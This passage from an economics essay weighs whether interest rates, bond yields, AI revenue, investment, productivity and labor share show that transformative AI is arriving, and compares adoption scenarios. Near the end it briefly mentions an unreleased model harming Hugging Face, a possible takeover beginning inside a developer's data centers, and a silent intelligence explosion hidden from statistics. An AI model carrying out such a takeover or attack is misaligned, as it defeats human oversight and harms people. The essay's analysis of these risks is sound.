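The argument holds only if growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. Chow and colleagues name two cases in which it wouldn't. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay just as valuable. In both cases, rates would still rise if investors expected extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

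Interest rates also depend on who gets the gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A likely reason is that the gains go mainly to shareholders, while everyone else fears for their income and wants safe bonds. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that people might compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

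Bond market reactions to model releases don't settle whether investors expect transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around the dates of 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which would be a surprising response to good news about AI. The paper lists other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

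Either rising or falling rates could therefore mean that investors expect transformative AI, so only a very large move would be informative. A ten-year real rate of 8% would be hard to explain unless investors expected explosive growth or a catastrophe, or seriously doubted that the government would repay its debts.

Markets could also be wrong. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, and they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. An investor who thinks markets are underestimating it can bet on higher rates, but one who expects a catastrophe profits only if other investors come to agree before it happens. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates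 didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### Why rates have risen

Real rates have risen a lot, but AI is only one of several possible causes. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They thought about 70% of AI's effect came from hopes for productivity gains and 25% from AI companies' borrowing. Those hopes would then account for about 14% of the total rise in yields.

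Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) doubt even that. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, they studied the real rate that investors expect in the long run, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI news, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

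The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for higher yields, based on data about national saving and investment (*Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, 2026). A sell-off in AI shares in early November provided another test. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen when investors lost confidence in it, but Brooks found that they barely moved (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026). However, the test covered only one week, and investors may have worried about data center regulation without changing their minds about what AI will eventually do.

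### What the economy looked like in late 2026

Revenue has beaten forecasts more clearly than any other measure. According to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.3% of US output of roughly $32 trillion. If their revenue doubled every year, it would reach about 5% of today's output in four years, but few companies of that size have ever grown so fast.

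The revenue so far could also have come from a very popular ordinary product. Customers may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, and some of the money may come from other AI companies. Revenue would be stronger evidence if it kept doubling while customers in many industries renewed their contracts.

Investment has grown quickly too. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending shows what the firms really expect. But to justify the spending, productivity within the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7, which is a big change for one industry but far from an industrial revolution. The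 firms may also be overinvesting because each fears falling behind the others.

Large technology companies are increasingly borrowing the money they spend on AI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to pass $300 billion for the year, and that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Borrowing on this scale shows that lenders expect to be repaid, but it would look much the same in a bubble.

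The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the revised estimate Axios reported in November. That is fast for a rich country, but output would take over 16 years to double at that pace. Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. If the five firms spent an extra $380 billion in 2026, all on American goods and labor, that would add about 1.2 percentage points to the year's growth. The true contribution is smaller because they import many of the chips. Consumer spending also contributed to the third quarter's growth. Growth in a single quarter often reverses in the next.

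Productivity growth looks more ordinary. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, had earlier estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, attributed the excitement about productivity more to expectations than to anything visible in the hard data.

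AI has probably not raised national productivity much yet, because people use it for so little of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts generative AI's share of US work hours at 5.7% in mid-2025. If it made those hours 25% more productive, total output per hour would be about 1.4% higher, and that gain would be spread over all the years since people began using it. Productivity can also rise because companies cut their least productive jobs, or because output recovers faster than hiring.

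Labor's share of income is at a record low. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI replacing workers would lower labor's share, but capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus wrote. At the rate he found, half a percentage point a year, labor's share would take about 60 more years to fall to 20%.

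Profits at companies that sell AI hardware may explain some of the drop in labor's share of income. Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. At that rate, a year's profit would equal about 0.8% of US income, although some of it may belong in other countries' accounts. Profits like these lower labor's share even if AI hasn't replaced any workers. The evidence for replacement would be stronger if labor's share were falling mainly in industries that use a lot of AI, such as law, accounting and customer service.

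### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity, because replacing a steam engine with a motor brought only small gains. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

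"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool that hospitals bought to detect sepsis had done well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it had learned to look at whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers had to prove each version safe before they could put more cars on the road and learn from them.

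They also doubt that AI will suddenly make human labor worthless. When machines take over a task, it gets cheaper, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

One way to test this view is to track the share of work hours that involve AI. In The Economist's figures, it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, or very roughly three points a year. At that pace, AI would be part of half of all work hours in about 14 years, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale. If the share instead doubled every year, it would reach half in about three years, which would count against their view. So would hospitals, courts and factories adopting new models within months of release, or large numbers of displaced workers failing to find new tasks.

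The revenue figures are mild evidence against slow adoption. But according to The Economist, people use Claude mainly for writing code. Programmers can catch many mistakes by running the program, so fast adoption in programming doesn't show that hospitals will also adopt AI quickly.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, the imminent period could be close. They say their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. But a model can do harm before any customer adopts it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in the attack on Hugging Face. A takeover that began in a developer's own data centers could happen before factories reorganized around AI.

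### Which transformation comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three ways AI might first change the world dramatically. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up many industries and fields of research, and society has some time to adapt before an intelligence explosion. In the "epistemics first" scenario, AI starts by changing how people find information and make decisions.

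Economic data would give very little warning on the first path and plenty on the second. It might also miss much of the third, since better decisions and free answers to questions have no price for statisticians to record. Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the silent path, because today's systems already seem close to being able to transform other areas and technologies rarely improve in huge jumps. The rapid growth in revenue and investment fits the start of a turbocharged economy, but it would also fit a silent explosion, because the same sales fund AI research and the same data centers run it.

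The silent path is possible partly because of how output is measured in national accounts. When a company does research for its own use, statisticians generally value that research at what it cost. If AI agents make ten times as many discoveries for the same money, measured output doesn't change until the company sells a better product or other firms use that product to produce more.

The figures also arrive late and change afterward. The revised growth estimate for the third quarter came out eight weeks after the quarter ended. In early 2026, the government cut its count of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which made that year's productivity look better. In the earlier worked example of an intelligence explosion, research becomes ten times as fast in 17 months. Statisticians would publish only five or six quarterly growth figures in that time, and the biggest effects might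 not appear in any of them.

Calm figures are therefore less reassuring the more likely the silent path seems. Suppose, for illustration, that calm output and productivity figures are 95% likely if the imminent period hasn't begun, 95% likely if it has begun silently, and 20% likely if it has begun through a turbocharged economy. Someone who starts with a 20% probability that it has begun, and thinks the two paths equally likely, should lower that probability to 13% after seeing calm figures. If they instead thought the silent path 90% likely, they should lower it only to 19%.

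A developer's revenue growth could even slow just as its research sped up. If its model were very good at AI research, the developer might take chips away from customers and use them to run more copies of the model for its own research. Investors might then mistakenly conclude that demand for AI was fading.
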